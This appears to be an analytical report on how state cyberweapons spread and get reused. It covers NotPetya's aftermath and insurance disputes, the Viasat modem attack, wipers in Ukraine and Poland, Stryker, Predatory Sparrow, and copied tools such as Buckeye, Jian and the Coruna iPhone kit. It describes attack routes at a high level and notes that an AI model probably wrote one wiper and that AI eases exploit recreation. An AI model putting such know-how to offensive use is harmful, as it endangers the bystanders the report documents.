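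### What the attack cost Russia politically

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the attack. Britain formally did so only in February 2018, and the United States followed within hours. The White House promised "international consequences", but the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the other governments made no such promise in their statements. In March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, citing NotPetya as one reason. In July 2020 the European Union sanctioned the GRU unit it held responsible.

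In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of that unit, known as Unit 74455. The indictment accuses four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. It puts the combined losses of three victims, Heritage Valley, FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express and a large American drug maker, at nearly $1 billion. All six officers lived in Russia, so a trial was unlikely.

These measures did not stop the unit. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that in April 2018, a month after the American sanctions, it targeted investigators of the Novichok poisonings in Britain, and that in 2019 it targeted Georgia's parliament. The unit may have become more careful about releasing worms, but the indictment does not show that.

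Johansmeyer takes the weak response as a sign that NotPetya did little harm. He notes that, except perhaps in Ukraine, it cost less than 0.2 per cent of GDP, the low end of the range insurance researchers have proposed as the threshold for an economically significant cyberattack. He therefore argues that governments should worry less about spillover. He is right that the world economy absorbed the loss easily. But a hospital system can lose its surgical computers for a week with barely any effect on GDP, and governments may have held back because they feared escalation or had few good options, not because they thought the harm was small.

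### Who pays for a state's attack?

Since nobody could make Russia pay, the victims turned to their insurers. Merck had warned in its annual report that there might be disputes over coverage. Its property insurance covered damage to data and software but excluded losses from hostile or warlike action by a government. Its insurers argued that the exclusion applied because NotPetya was an attack by the Russian state on Ukraine.

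A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute. The appeals court held that the war exclusion applied only to events that involved military action, and that an attack on customers of an accounting program did not qualify, even if a state had carried it out. The insurers could have explicitly excluded state cyberattacks but had not. Merck settled with them in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

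The insurer Zurich refused a $100 million claim from Mondelēz on the same grounds. Mondelēz sued in Illinois in 2018 and settled in 2022, so the court never decided whether the exclusion applied. The terms of both settlements are confidential.

By publicly blaming the Russian military, Britain and the United States also gave insurers evidence for refusing to pay the companies that Russia had harmed. The New Jersey ruling limited this problem for older policies with similar wording, but it gave insurers a reason to change the wording. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market that, starting in March 2023, their standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Bystanders may therefore have less protection against another NotPetya than Merck and Mondelēz had in 2017.

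## Viasat and later wipers: spillover without a worldwide worm

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers cut off satellite internet customers across Europe. They broke into the network of KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat, and disabled customers' modems through the system that technicians used to manage them. Unlike NotPetya, the attack did not need a worm to reach countries outside Ukraine. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May.

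### How the attack reached modems across Europe

The main public account is Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, which lets staff connect remotely, and moved to the part of the network that controlled the modems. They then sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, and these commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory. The management system could already reach every modem in that part of the network, so the attackers didn't need malware that copied itself from modem to modem.

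At 03:02 UTC, some modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes and did not reconnect. Technicians could repair a modem with a factory reset, but the modems could not download a fix while they were offline. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors.

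Most of the customers who lost service were outside Ukraine, which Russia was invading. Several thousand were in Ukraine and tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe. With NotPetya, by contrast, most of the infected computers were probably in Ukraine.

The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts in central Europe, many of them in Germany. The turbines kept generating electricity on automatic control, but Enercon could no longer monitor or reset them remotely.

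### Soldiers and wind turbines on one service

Russia hoped to cripple the Ukrainian military by attacking Viasat, according to an account of a Microsoft study in News Sniffer's *Many Russian Cyberattacks Failed in First Months of Ukraine War, Study Says*. Ukrainian forces used Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, and so did households, small firms and wind farms in other countries.

Viasat did separate some of its customers from the rest. The attack hit only one consumer-oriented section of the network, which a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat ran on Viasat's behalf. Company officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that none of the government customers on KA-SAT lost service, because extra controls protected them. The separation protected the customers Viasat managed directly, but if the attack also disrupted Ukraine's military, some of its units must have been using the consumer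 section, as German wind turbines were.

The attack's military effect is uncertain. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, Steinbrecher's entry in a case collection run by NATO's cyber defence centre, cites a Reuters report in which the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Zhora later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the military relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite as a backup. The attackers may have gained little despite the disruption they caused abroad.

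Viasat has not said whether the attackers could tell which modems were in Ukraine and so could have spared other countries. Viasat itself could tell, since it traced the first malicious traffic to Ukraine. Sparing particular customers would have been harder, because Viasat sold the service wholesale and only its distributors dealt with the people and companies who used it. To find out that thousands of wind turbines depended on the network, the attackers would probably have needed records that Viasat did not hold.

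### Wipers that stayed inside local networks

Hours before the invasion, the Slovak security company ESET (2022) detected HermeticWiper, which disables a computer by corrupting its data. ESET found it on hundreds of systems in at least five Ukrainian organisations. The attackers had also built a small worm, HermeticWizard, to spread the wiper across a local network. Like fast16, the worm used Windows's own file-sharing and administration features.

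The security company Recorded Future compared nine wipers from the conflict and found that only HermeticWiper came with a worm. The worm was limited to local addresses in the victim's network. The nine wipers shared no obvious code, so the attackers apparently wrote new ones instead of improving an old one. A program that only destroys data is fairly easy to write, and getting it into the right network takes most of the effort.

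HermeticWiper's victims differed from NotPetya's mainly in how the attackers reached them. HermeticWiper's attackers broke into a few chosen organisations, whereas NotPetya arrived through accounting software that businesses all over Ukraine used. Even so, Symantec reported HermeticWiper at an organisation outside Ukraine, in Lithuania.

Russian hackers were still choosing victims individually three years later. In July 2025 an espionage group broke into a Ukrainian grain logistics company with a malicious email attachment. The group apparently then handed its access to Sandworm, the Russian military unit accused of releasing NotPetya, and Sandworm wiped the company's data in September (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*). SecurityWeek reported that Sandworm also used wipers against Ukrainian government, energy and logistics targets that year.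 In October 2026 ESET described the first wiper attack by hackers linked to Belarus, on a Ukrainian manufacturer important to the country's transport. An ESET researcher counted Belarus as the sixth country to use wipers (quoted in Cimpanu, 2026, *Belarusian state hackers get on the data-wiping train*).

### Had Russia learned from NotPetya?

Russia released NotPetya, a worm that spread worldwide, in 2017, when it had less reason to hurt Ukraine than in 2022. The National Interest's *Why Russia’s Cyber Warriors Haven't Crippled Ukraine* argues that Moscow avoided large-scale destructive code in order to control escalation, and cites NotPetya's spread. SecurityInfoWatch's *Russia-Ukraine war, and the fears of NotPetya-style attacks* suggests that Russia feared bringing NATO into the war. Both explanations are inferred from Russia's actions, because no Russian order or testimony is public.

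HermeticWizard's limit is the most direct evidence of restraint, because a programmer had to add it, but the attackers could have had good reasons for it even if they did not care about bystanders. A worm that searches the whole internet attracts attention, and without an exploit like EternalBlue it would rarely get into strangers' computers anyway.

The Viasat attack cut off customers in several NATO countries within hours of HermeticWiper's release, which is hard to explain if Russia was determined to avoid harming those countries. Perhaps the planners thought cutting off internet access was less provocative than destroying data, or never checked who else used the satellite.

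Russia's aims had also changed. NotPetya damaged as much of Ukraine's economy as it could reach, while an invading army wants particular ministries and communications links to fail at particular times. A worm is a poor tool for that because its makers cannot control where or when it spreads. Chris Inglis, then the American national cyber director, offered a different guess in April 2022 while asking why Russia had done so little in cyberspace against NATO and the United States. He thought the Russians had expected a quick victory and "were distracted" when the war went badly.

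In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Bateman (2022) examines why the attacks had so little military effect. He attributes this to several causes, including Russia's limited capabilities and the defensive work of Ukraine and its partners. Good defence can explain why many wipers did little damage in Ukraine, but it explains less well why they stayed there. Even the wipers that succeeded stayed in the networks where the attackers had put them, because most had no means of spreading further.

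Luck is not needed to explain this containment either, because it is the normal result when attackers break into each network separately and eight of nine wipers have no worm. It is unclear why the attackers worked this way for years. The war was a sufficient reason, and the memory of NotPetya may have been another, but public evidence is not enough to separate the two motives.

### Poland: the malware had no part in sparing the customers

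By the end of 2025, fear of NATO's reaction was no longer enough to protect a NATO member. On 29 December, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

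At the farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that connects each site to the grid operator, often after logging in with default passwords. The farms lost contact with the operators but kept generating electricity, much as the Enercon turbines had. The attackers might have been able to interrupt generation too with the access they had, but CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

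The large heat plant came closer to serious damage. The attackers used the plant's own administration system to distribute a wiper. It had started to run on more than 100 machines when security software detected the changes to files and stopped it. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly altered version and failed.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers did shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system there. They got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any device on it communicate with any other. The plant's operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and nobody lost heating.

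The known damage stayed within the organisations the attackers had entered. But the customers kept their heat because of security software and alert operators, and CERT Polska describes no target check in the wiper that would have protected anyone. The manufacturer was also something of a bystander, as it had no connection to the energy companies. CERT Polska thinks the attackers picked it opportunistically. Someone had earlier stolen its firewall settings and published them, including on a criminal forum.

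An AI language model probably wrote much of the wiper used on the manufacturer, including a function that was meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file but made wiping slower. According to Cimpanu's summary of its findings, ESET had not seen AI substantially change state hackers' activity in the six months before October 2026. Still, if a model can write a usable wiper, attackers have less reason to copy someone else's.

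The two main investigations disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which had never been publicly tied to a destructive attack. ESET attributed the attack on an energy company to Sandworm with medium confidence. CERT Polska also noticed similarities to Sandworm's wipers but judged them too weak to establish who was responsible.

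### Stryker and Caracas

In March 2026 attackers wiped employees' devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company, without any sign of malware. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026) describes a remote wipe through the company's internal Microsoft systems. As in the Viasat attack, a tool for managing thousands of devices could also be used to disable them.

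Handala, which presents itself as an activist group, claimed the attack as retaliation for military strikes on Iran. DomainTools (2026) assessed with high confidence that it is a front aligned with Iran's intelligence ministry. Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and closed offices in 79 countries, according to AFP's *Iran hacking group claims attack on US medical company* (2026). The group had reason to exaggerate those numbers, but Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026), citing a company memo and a person familiar with the matter, confirms that the attack crippled Stryker's operations worldwide.

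The harm also reached Stryker's customers. Its medical devices continued to work, but NetSec.News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Claim Cyberattack on U.S. Medical Device Manufacturer Stryker* reported that the company had trouble processing orders, making products and shipping them. Customers had to order through sales representatives. Nobody seems to have measured how this affected hospitals or patients.

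The blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the American raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is a less certain case of cyber sabotage. President Trump credited it to "a certain expertise we have", and former officials and security experts saw signs of a military cyber operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). But Brumfield reports in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* that photographs and videos show heavy physical damage to at least three substations. Malware may have caused some of the blackout, but how much is unknown, so the case is poor evidence of how far such an attack spreads.

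### Predatory Sparrow's claim to protect the innocent

Predatory Sparrow has publicly claimed to limit the harm it does. It calls itself a group of activists, but researchers believe a state runs or sponsors it, and they usually suspect Israel. On 27 June 2022 it attacked three Iranian steelmakers, then published a video that appears to show workers leaving part of a plant shortly before a machine spews fire and molten steel. The group said it had acted "carefully to protect innocent individuals", according to Tidy's BBC article *Predatory Sparrow*. Tidy places the fire at Mobarakeh Steel, the company through which Stuxnet had most likely spread, while WIRED places it at Khouzestan Steel.

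The video gives the claim some support. If it is genuine, the attackers could see the factory floor and seem to have waited until it was clear. Mobarakeh's chief executive said nobody was hurt, but he also said the attack had not affected operations, so he had an interest in playing it down. The attackers chose which footage to publish, and even that footage shows people coming back to fight the fire with hoses. The attackers could not control what the workers did once the fire had started, although they could decide when to start it.

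Predatory Sparrow had also warned Iran's emergency services before an attack in October 2021 that took the country's fuel payment system offline. CCDCOE's *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)* lists the warning under the steel attack, but Tidy's article, its apparent source, links the warning to the fuel attack. A warning might help ambulance crews prepare, but it did not help drivers who needed petrol. Seriously Risky Business, a security newsletter, said the most interesting part of these operations was how far the group went to look responsible. A state that wants to present its sabotage as lawful has good reason to appear responsible, whether or not it takes much care in practice.

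The group's attack on Bank Sepah on 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, is a harder case because the bank handles the pay of Iran's military but also processed more than a billion transactions a month. An engineer at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks, wrote that data at both the main and backup sites was corrupted, according to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). Staff had to rebuild the system from partial offline backups. Basic card payments returned by 20 June. The engineer said full recovery came on 27 June, but Iran International reported in mid-July that cash machines and online banking had barely worked until recently.

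The Record relayed local reports that petrol stations using Sepah for payments had trouble and that some government employees were paid late, but it could not verify them. A second bank, Pasargad, also lost data. Predatory Sparrow claimed only the Sepah attack, so Pasargad may have been an unannounced target or hit by accident. The group also took more than $90 million from Nobitex, a cryptocurrency exchange that Fortune (2025) said mainly serves Iranian users.

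Predatory Sparrow's record therefore supports a narrow version of its claim. The group seems to have tried to avoid deaths in the steel attack, and no source reports any. But its bank attack harmed civilians, because it wiped the records of a bank used by both soldiers and ordinary customers, along with the backups that would have let those customers use their accounts again sooner.

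## Tools copied without a public leak, from Shamoon to Coruna

In April 2012, long before the wiper attack on Bank Sepah, somebody used malware known as Wiper against Iran's oil ministry and national oil company. Four months later a wiper called Shamoon struck Saudi Aramco, the state oil company of Iran's main regional rival. The NSA blamed Iran and thought Iran had learned from the attack on its own oil industry.

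The Shadow Brokers' leak gave everyone the NSA's exploits at once, but tools can also spread without the public hearing about it, and outsiders may not find out until years later. A state can imitate an attack it has suffered, capture a tool while somebody is using it, or buy one from its maker, a broker or a thief.

### Shamoon: a copied idea

Shamoon stole passwords, wiped data and stopped computers from restarting. It hit about 35,000 of Aramco's computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The main evidence that Iran was imitating an earlier attack is a secret NSA document from April 2013, which the whistleblower Edward Snowden gave to the press. NSA staff prepared it for a planned meeting with their British counterparts. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) quotes the relevant passage. In it, the NSA describes Shamoon as the first such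 attack it had seen from Iran, calls the April 2012 attack on Iran's oil industry "similar", and says Iran has shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others".

This is evidence of a copied method, not of copied code. The material The Intercept quotes doesn't mention shared code or explain exactly what Iran had learned. Iran's programmers hardly needed Wiper's code, since wipers are fairly easy to write. A wiper that works well may also erase most traces of itself, leaving its victim little to copy. Iran may simply have learned that a state could wipe an oil company's computers without starting a war.

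Revenge could also explain the resemblance. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Iran may have been responding to Wiper, and a government that wanted to retaliate in kind would have picked an oil company whether or not it had studied the original attack. The NSA document cites intercepted communications as evidence that Iran was retaliating when it flooded American banks with internet traffic, but that was a different campaign. The published passages contain no comparable evidence that Iran had studied Wiper.

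Iran did find some real Western tools. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) reported that the same document describes American and British efforts to contain the damage from "Iran's discovery of computer network exploitation tools". Neither article reports that Iran used them. Two Chinese groups did build their own tools from captured or stolen NSA ones.

### Buckeye: a tool probably rebuilt from recorded traffic

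In 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* revealed that a spying group of that name had used variants of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Other researchers link the group to China, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members in 2017. In the earliest known case, on 31 March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium.

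Buckeye was installing a version of DoublePulsar, the backdoor that other attackers later combined with EternalBlue. To get it onto a computer, the group exploited two Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about in 2016. Two of the NSA's exploits relied on one of these flaws, and Buckeye seems to have found the other by itself.

Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the tools. It found the evidence most consistent with Buckeye having recorded network traffic, possibly during an NSA attack, and built its own version from the recording.

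An exploit that works over a network consists of messages sent to the target computer. The attackers can later delete their files from that computer, but they can't take back messages that somebody has recorded. Encryption only partly solves this problem, because the flawed program must be able to read the messages that trigger the flaw. Someone copying the exploit from a recording isn't told why the attackers wrote each message as they did, so they have to work out which parts matter and fill in whatever is missing.

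Buckeye's tools fit this account fairly well. The group never used the NSA's program for launching and managing its exploits, which suggests that it had only a few of the agency's tools. It also had to find a software flaw of its own for a step that the NSA's exploits handled in other ways, which a thief with the whole collection would presumably have had less need to do.

Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also worked on newer versions of Windows than the one the Shadow Brokers published, and it had an extra layer of disguise that Symantec thought the original developers might have written. Buckeye therefore probably got the tool from a different source than the Shadow Brokers did. Symantec also considered whether it came from a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider, but found less support for either.

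Buckeye improved what it had copied, and by September 2016 its tool worked on more types of Windows computer. In 2017 the tool appeared in attacks in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. The group's known activity stopped in mid-2017, but somebody kept using the tool until at least September 2018. The latest version Symantec found dates from 23 March 2019, 11 days after Microsoft patched the second flaw. Buckeye may have passed the tool to another group, or carried on with new malware that nobody has connected to Buckeye.

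Eric Chien, a director at Symantec, told CBS News that the company had never seen this happen before. But another Chinese group had done it earlier.

### Jian: a copy made from the original files

*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a report from the security company Check Point, describes the older case. Jian is an exploit that gives intruders full control of a Windows computer they have already entered. In March 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw that Jian uses and attributed the exploit to APT31, a Chinese group. Itkin and Cohen showed that APT31 had cloned Jian from EpMe, an exploit that the NSA's hackers had by 2013. The clone dates from around October 2014, two and a half years before the Shadow Brokers published the original.

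The evidence of copied code is strong. A shared flaw alone would prove little, but the two programs also shared details that didn't affect whether the exploit worked. For example, both named a printer driver with the same two Asian characters, a pair that speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean agreed meant nothing. Both also named a window "h", as the NSA's exploits had done since at least 2008.

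APT31's mistakes make clear that it copied the exploit from the NSA, rather than the other way around. Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's version contained the same code because it shared a component with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers apparently left the code in because they didn't know they could remove it. They also added a message about an "overflow", a different kind of error from the one the exploit used. They didn't fully understand the exploit, but they could still use it for at least two years.

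APT31 had both the 32-bit and the 64-bit versions of EpMe, so Itkin and Cohen concluded that it had obtained the actual files. They suggest three ways this could have happened. The NSA may have used the exploit against a Chinese target that caught it. The NSA may have attacked a third party's network while APT31 was monitoring it. Or APT31 may have stolen the exploit by breaking into the computers from which the NSA ran its operations. In the first two cases, the NSA would have exposed the exploit by using it.

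An attacker can study a target's defences before risking a valuable tool, but it is much harder to find out whether a rival intelligence service is already inside the same network. A poorly defended target may therefore be riskier than a well-defended one. A foreign ministry with poor security might never notice the attack, but several other states may have broken in, and any of them could save a copy of the tool.

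Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which suggests that APT31 used it against an American target. If so, losing control of EpMe harmed the United States in two ways: a rival used an American exploit against American industry, and its discovery there led to the patch that stopped the NSA's own version from working.

Itkin and Cohen could prove the copying only because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. Even then, EpMe was public for almost four years before anyone reported the match. Researchers cannot make this comparison when the original remains secret, so other states may well be using copies that nobody has recognised.

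### Coruna: from a surveillance customer to criminals

Coruna is an iPhone exploit kit, a collection of exploits with a program that picks the right ones for each phone. A victim only has to visit a website on a vulnerable iPhone. Coruna's known users have installed spyware with it rather than sabotage malware, but the exploits could deliver other payloads.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits that form five chains. Each chain breaks through an iPhone's defences one after another until the attacker controls the phone. Together, the chains cover every version of iOS from 13.0 (released in September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

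Google saw three users of the Coruna kit in 2025. In February it captured part of the kit from a customer of a surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian spying group placed the same exploits on hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops and local services, and attacked only selected iPhone users in one location. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the whole kit on many fake finance websites to attack visitors regardless of location.

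The criminals supplied their own payload. It searched photos for QR codes and notes for terms such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", and it stole from cryptocurrency apps. Its activity messages were in Chinese, while native English speakers had written the comments in the exploits. In at least one attack the criminals used a test version of the kit, which revealed the developers' internal names, including "Coruna". Google collected the complete kit from the criminals' websites. Each new user therefore gave others another chance to obtain the tool, especially if they were careless with it.

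Google did not find out how Coruna changed hands, but it thought the kit's path suggested "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". The exploits were no longer really zero-days, though. In January 2024, 13 months before Google caught anyone using Coruna, Apple fixed the flaw used by the first exploit that Google identified.

Reselling an exploit after the flaw is patched would make commercial sense. A government that wants to spy on a particular minister has little use for the exploit once the minister's phone has the patch. A criminal can steal money from anyone, so he can still use it against the thousands of people who never update their phones. The original owner loses little by selling the exploit and can keep a copy.

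### Was Coruna an American tool?

Google does not name Coruna's maker. The claim that the kit is American comes mainly from two news reports, both quoted in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026). Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the mobile security company iVerify, told WIRED that Coruna was "very likely" an American government tool. He said it had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled modules already publicly attributed to the US government. Two anonymous former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris then told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. Both had known about the company's iPhone tools.

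The evidence that Coruna is American comes from two anonymous sources and one company's reading of the code. These are independent enough to make an American origin more likely than not, but Schneier's conclusion that Coruna was "definitely" American is too strong for this evidence.

Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) concludes that one of the new kit's exploits is an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky uncovered in 2023 after noticing suspicious activity from several iPhones on its own office Wi-Fi. Apple fixed the flaws that the campaign exploited after Kaspersky reported them.

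In its press release, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had made the core exploits in both Triangulation and Coruna. Coruna contains five exploits for the core of iOS, all based on the same source code, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky had exposed Triangulation. The shared flaws alone would not have shown a link between the two tools, because their details had long been public and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the Triangulation code.

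That makes it unlikely that somebody assembled Coruna from captured pieces, the way Buckeye probably built its tool. The original developers, or someone with their source code, had continued the work. Kaspersky's comparison connects Coruna to Triangulation, but does not by itself connect either to a government.

### An executive who sold exploits to Russia

Trenchant certainly lost some of its exploits. In February 2026 an American court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager, to 87 months in prison for stealing them and selling them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* does not name his employer, but CyberScoop identifies it as Trenchant. Uren (2025) names the broker as Operation Zero, which claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

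Williams admitted taking eight exploit components over three years. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. His sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The company estimated its loss at $35 million, which does not include any harm to people whose devices the buyers may have attacked.

Williams signed contracts with the broker, Operation Zero, that entitled him to further payments for support after the sale. This support can make a stolen exploit much more useful. Buckeye and APT31 had to figure out how the NSA's tools worked, and APT31 made mistakes, but Operation Zero could ask Williams, who knew the product.

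Schneier thought Williams's sale might explain how the United States lost control of Coruna, which is plausible, but no public evidence proves it. Trenchant reportedly made at least part of the kit, Williams sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, and a suspected Russian group later used Coruna in Ukraine. But the Department of Justice does not mention Coruna. Williams admitted selling eight components, whereas the kit has 23 exploits, although one component could contain several. Google also first saw a surveillance company's customer using Coruna, not the Russian group. The broker might have sold it to both, or the kit might have leaked by another route.

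### Coruna becomes a common criminal tool

Coruna spread further among criminals in the months after Google's March 2026 report. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, describe a criminal operation that bought online advertisements to bring iPhone users to its websites. Between 12 May and 17 November they linked it to more than 480 advertising domains and found it had targeted over 47 countries.

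The operation checked which version of iOS a visitor's phone was running and then chose among up to four exploit kits. Besides Coruna, these included DarkSword, which works on some versions of iOS 18. Google had also seen DarkSword used by customers of a surveillance company and by the same suspected Russian group. The operation's code included a comment that a third kit "fills post-Coruna gap". Coruna no longer worked on newer phones, but the criminals could keep using it on older ones and add other exploits as needed.

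iVerify's figures give some idea of how common these infections are. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reported that the company had found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' phones. About 75 per cent of all its detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. If the same share applies to consumers, that is about 80 infections from the two kits in every 100,000 scans. It would be wrong to apply this rate to all iPhones, because people may be more likely to scan a phone that they already suspect. iVerify also sells protection against such attacks.

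On 30 November WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update, even if it had found no sign of an attack on their phone. Days earlier the head of Telegram had warned that attackers were hacking iPhones "on a massive scale". Neither company named the exploits, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) lists kits such as Coruna and DarkSword as the likely cause.

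Unlike NHS Digital before WannaCry, WhatsApp can enforce its warning by refusing to work on unpatched phones. If it carries out this plan, many people who have ignored updates for years will probably install one within weeks, and Coruna will then stop working on many of the phones it can still infect.

### AI can help people understand a captured tool

The fast16 sample had been in a malware collection for more than eight years when SentinelOne's researchers deciphered it with the help of AI. The AI apparently helped turn compiled machine instructions back into something a person can follow, which is one of the slowest parts of the job.

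Anyone who wants to reuse a captured tool has to do much of the same work. A state that finds malware on its own network could use AI to learn how the exploit works, which parts it can remove and how to adapt it to a newer version of Windows. With such help, APT31 might have noticed that Jian's code for Windows 2000 was useless. Weaker groups could benefit more, since they presumably don't understand many captured tools well enough to use them now.

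AI may also make copying harder to prove. Itkin and Cohen recognised Jian as a copy from leftovers such as the meaningless characters and the window called "h". An AI model that rewrote the exploit from scratch could leave them out, and researchers would have trouble telling a copy from an independent discovery.

There is a little evidence that the criminals who acquired Coruna used AI. Google noticed that some comments in their payload contained emojis and read as if a language model had written them. But the payload was the easier part of the attack, and Coruna's original developers wrote the exploits that got it onto the phone.

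Attackers can also use AI to recreate an exploit without obtaining the original, by working backwards from the patch, as in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. Human researchers had already recreated exploits for the Triangulation flaws once the details were public, but this took scarce skills that AI makes easier to get. Once a state's exploit is discovered, others may therefore have an equivalent sooner than before.

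### Does a leaked exploit matter less if AI can make new ones?

Capable attackers gain less from somebody else's exploits if they can make their own cheaply. If an exploit costs $2 million to develop, a rival who steals it saves $2 million. If AI cuts the development cost to $20,000, the theft saves only $20,000, and the original owner has less reason to worry about losing the exploit. For a major state with good AI models and experienced hackers, the saving might be negligible.

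The tests described earlier are fairly good evidence that flaws are becoming cheaper to find. But attackers still have to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and an attack on an iPhone needs several exploits that work together reliably. Google considered Coruna's most advanced exploits especially valuable because they used unpublished techniques for getting past Apple's defences. Attackers can combine such techniques with newly discovered flaws. A leak of this kind may therefore also make it cheaper for the recipient to develop new exploits, even after Apple patches the original flaws.

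Criminals' behavior in late 2026 also suggests that leaked tools still matter to them. They were paying for advertisements to spread Coruna, although it worked only on phones that had not been updated for almost three years. If they could easily have made exploits for up-to-date phones, they would have had far more potential victims.

But this is weak evidence about what they could make. A copied tool takes almost no effort to run, so criminals would probably keep using it against old phones even if they had something better for new ones. The operation that Roshan and Stein studied had also prepared for much newer versions of iOS, up to 26.3, though the exploit for that version was missing from the code they found.

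A leak can still harm bystanders even if exploits are easy to make. North Korea's programmers might eventually have made an exploit like EternalBlue themselves, but the leak gave them a working one while many hospitals were still unpatched. A leak like that would stop making a difference only if AI could give the same people equally reliable exploits just as quickly. Major states may be close to that point for some kinds of software, but most criminals are probably further away.

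## What decided how far each tool spread and who reused it

Criminals, spies and at least one other state reused EternalBlue, while nobody is known to have reused fast16. The table compares these tools with the other main cases. Gauss, which Kaspersky revealed in 2012, and Coruna are spying tools, but both offer evidence on how to prevent copying.

| Tool | Means of spread | Spread limit | Target check | Reach | Harm to outsiders | What others reused |
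|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 (2005) | Local network | Private or neighbouring addresses only | Narrow: uranium in a simulated implosion | Unknown; one known sample | None known | Nothing known |
| Stuxnet (2010) | USB sticks, local networks, project files | Three computers per stick; stop date | Narrow: one plant's equipment | About 100,000 computers | Clean-up work; no confirmed damage | Shortcut exploit |
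| Gauss (2012) | Partly unknown; USB sticks carried the payload | Unknown | Payload locked to one setup | More than 2,500 infections | Spying; payload's purpose unknown | Nothing known |
| WannaCry (2017) | Worm using EternalBlue | None, apart from the kill switch | None | At least 200,000 computers | Locked files, cancelled hospital appointments | Had itself reused EternalBlue |
| NotPetya (2017) | Software update, then worm | None that worked | None | Estimates range from about 200,000 to more than 500,000 computers | Billions of dollars | Much of its code, in BadRabbit |
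| Viasat attack (2022) | Management commands, no worm | Not needed | None known | Tens of thousands of modems | Lost internet service across Europe | Nothing known |
| HermeticWiper (2022) | Separate break-ins, then local worm | Local addresses only | None known | Hundreds of systems | One known victim in Lithuania | Nothing known |
| Coruna (2025) | Hacked or fake websites | None known | Varied with the user | Criminal campaigns in dozens of countries | Theft from iPhone owners | The whole kit |

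### Access, limits and checks

How far a tool spread depended first on how its makers could reach the target. Attackers who already had a way in had little reason to let a tool copy itself further, as with fast16, HermeticWiper and the attack on Viasat modems. Stuxnet's makers lacked such access and had to infect many computers that would never lead to Natanz, while NotPetya's makers wanted it to spread widely within Ukraine.

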